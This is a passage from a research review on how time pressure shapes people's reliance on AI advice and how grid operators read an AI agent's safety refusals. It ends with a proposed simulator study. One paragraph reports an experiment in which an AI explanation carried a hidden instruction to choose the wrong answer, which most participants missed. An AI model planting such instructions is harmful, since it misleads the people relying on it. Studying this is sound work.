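For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A computer map of past bomb sites and insurgent activity favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of workload (β = −0.25). Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more.

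A similar conflict could arise in the control room if a colleague said the crew had left an hour ago but the agent found no release on record. The convoy result suggests that a busy operator might believe the colleague, but it is weak evidence. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the workload or set a deadline. The students estimated their workload afterwards on a scale, and their answers to its questions were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.49, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Distrusting the map may also have made the task feel like more work, rather than the workload causing the distrust.

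Experiments that do impose time limits more often find that people rely more on the machine. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people use a set of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and a poorer or wrong one otherwise. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw a timer that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. Some saw the AI's advice at the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

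| When the advice appeared | Timer | Seconds per alien | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Poor or wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| At the start | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

With a timer, people who saw the advice at the start answered almost twice as fast but followed bad advice much more often. The increase was smaller for those who had first worked out their own answer.

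*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found a smaller effect. In the study, 129 people judged whether two photos showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system. They changed their answer in 14.8% of cases after viewing the photos for 10 seconds, and in 17.7% after viewing them for 2 seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect.

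Time pressure affects experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of the assisted cases, an expert replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. A time limit made these errors larger but not more common. The experts also relied more on the AI when time was short, although those with more experience relied on it less overall.

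By contrast, Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise their first answer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and some earned a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Pressure improved their use of the AI's advice in some conditions and worsened it in others.

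All of these studies concern advice, which is usually easier to follow than to check. An operator who accepts a refusal still has to find another way to relieve Line A, whereas one who ignores it can complete the original plan by closing the switch from another terminal. The finding that hurried people rely on machines therefore applies better to the Eastfield offer than to the refusal. An operator with 40 seconds left may well approve the cut without checking it, so the agent needs to check it thoroughly before offering it.

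### Whether people read the reason

Many people skip explanations even when they have plenty of time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each participant made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% of those tested missed it.

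Skipping was not necessarily careless. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer. The hidden instruction also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. When the AI disagreed with them, they took about 1.8 times as long to make their final choice.

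A refusal always conflicts with what the operator wanted, so they may read it more carefully than these participants read an explanation that confirmed their choice. But a designer should not count on much more than five seconds of attention. That is enough time for 12 spoken words at 150 words a minute, so an 11-word refusal such as "Not done. Line B still off: no crew release on record" would fit.

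Layout can make a reason quicker to use. Spillner and colleagues found that participants took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written explanation as with none, but less than twice as long when the AI only highlighted the relevant data. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small screens. All of them delayed people's choices, but structured explanations that were always visible added less than half the delay of unstructured text. A control-room screen could always show the state of the line and the reason for a refusal in the same two places, so that the operator knows where to look.

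### The pull of a definite answer

Psychologists think that time pressure increases the need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer, because taking longer to think has worse consequences when a deadline is near. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a high need for closure were not especially dissatisfied with individual refusals, but the researchers did not test the effect of a deadline.

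The research they review links a high need for closure to seeking less information before deciding and to resisting new information afterwards. If a deadline has the same effects, we can infer three things about the operator:

- They will find "I can't do that right now" harder to accept than "Line B stays off", because the first leaves the question open.
- They may cling to the plan to use Line B, since they had already settled on it when the refusal arrived.
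- Once they give up on Line B, they may take the first alternative the agent offers.

These are inferences, and nobody seems to have tested them with AI refusals. The second inference conflicts with some of the evidence on advice, because Hua and colleagues' participants changed their answers more often under pressure. That may be because they had barely seen the photos and were unsure of their first answers. An operator who knows the network well may be much more confident in the original plan.

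### What to settle before the emergency

A network company can avoid part of the problem by giving operators some of the information before they are under pressure.

The screen could announce the limit in advance by showing "Under permit: no remote switching" beside Line B for as long as the permit is open. The operator might then never give the order, or would at least expect the refusal. Zheng and colleagues found that users' ratings depended most on whether a reply matched what they had expected, which supports giving notice, although their study did not test it. A general warning, such as "the agent sometimes refuses unsafe orders", is less useful than a notice about Line B and is unlikely to be enough. Hua and colleagues told participants that the facial recognition system was right 92.3% of the time, but participants who used it were right only 78% to 80% of the time, because they rejected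 some of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

Operators should practise the AI's refusal phrases in advance. Pilots can use "unable" because they learn it long before they need it. Specialists who tried to teach pilots the meaning of "Adjust vertical speed" found that training has limits, so the company should fix an ambiguous phrase before drilling it. Operators should also practise against the clock. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 159 people, a timer was on for some five-minute blocks and off for others. People who had worked with the timer kept answering quickly after it was turned off. Habits formed under pressure seem to last at least a few minutes, and they could be bad as well as good.

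If Line A's load is climbing towards its limit, the agent could warn the operator before the 120 seconds begin: "Line B unavailable if Line A overloads. Prepare Eastfield cut?" Cao found that people with less time to revise an answer usually relied less on the AI, which suggests that a late objection may influence the operator less, though that research concerned advice. Advice may also come too early. In the luggage-screening experiments in Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022), an automated aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only if its advice came after people had made their own assessment. The agent could therefore show the facts about Line B first and let the operator think of a plan before it suggests one. It should also finish checking an order before it starts any switching, so that it does not have to refuse halfway through.

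The permit number, the crew's last report and the overload calculations can stay behind a "Why?" button. The evidence for this is indirect, because Swaroop and colleagues leave the study of on-request help under time pressure to future research. In *Less or More*, explanations that appeared adaptively were no faster to use than short ones that were always visible, and people were less satisfied with the AI's recommendations. A hurried operator may also never press the button, so the refusal itself should always state that the crew release is missing.

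### A simulator study with a deadline

The experiment proposed earlier for studying overrides would compare reasons while holding the deadline constant. Researchers would also have to vary the deadline to find out whether results from unhurried people hold under time pressure.

A first experiment would need only two wordings, "Not done. Line B still off" and the same message with "no crew release on record" added. Researchers would randomly assign each operator to one wording and one deadline, either tight or generous. No operator should work under both deadlines, because participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study carried their hurried habits into the untimed blocks.

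A fixed limit of 120 seconds would put more pressure on some operators than on others. Researchers could instead time each operator in practice emergencies and base that operator's limit on the result. Someone who needed 100 seconds in practice might get 120 seconds in the hurried group or 400 in the unhurried one.

As in the earlier proposal, some refusals would be right and others wrong, with a valid release code for the operator to find. A few tasks would use soft stops, such as a late switching notice, because operators have no sanctioned way to override the permit on Line B.

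| Measure | What the researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Correct action | Whether the operator relieved Line A without endangering the crew, and used a valid release code when they had one |
| Time lost | Seconds from the start of the refusal to the first step that could help |
| Overrides | Use of the approved override on soft stops, counted separately for right and wrong refusals |
| Workarounds | Use of another terminal, false entries in the permit record, and reworded orders that add no new facts |

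The main result would be how much the deadline changes the benefit of the reason. Suppose the reason raises the share of correct actions from 60% to 80% among unhurried operators, but only from 50% to 55% among hurried ones. A designer who relied on the unhurried result would then expect a benefit of 20 points, when hurried operators would gain only 5.

Researchers would need about 313 independent decisions in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point difference. With ten refusals per operator and a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier proposal, they would need about 876 decisions, or 88 operators, per group. Several companies would have to take part to supply the roughly 350 operators required. Researchers could try the design on trainees first, but trainees may rely on the agent more than experienced operators do. They should also spread the refusals among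 many routine orders, because ten in a row would make the agent seem broken.

After the last emergency, the operators should rate the refusals on the same scales as in earlier studies. Researchers could then check whether the wording people like best also helps them act correctly. If it does, even in the hurried groups, designers could make more use of existing ratings from unhurried chatbot users.
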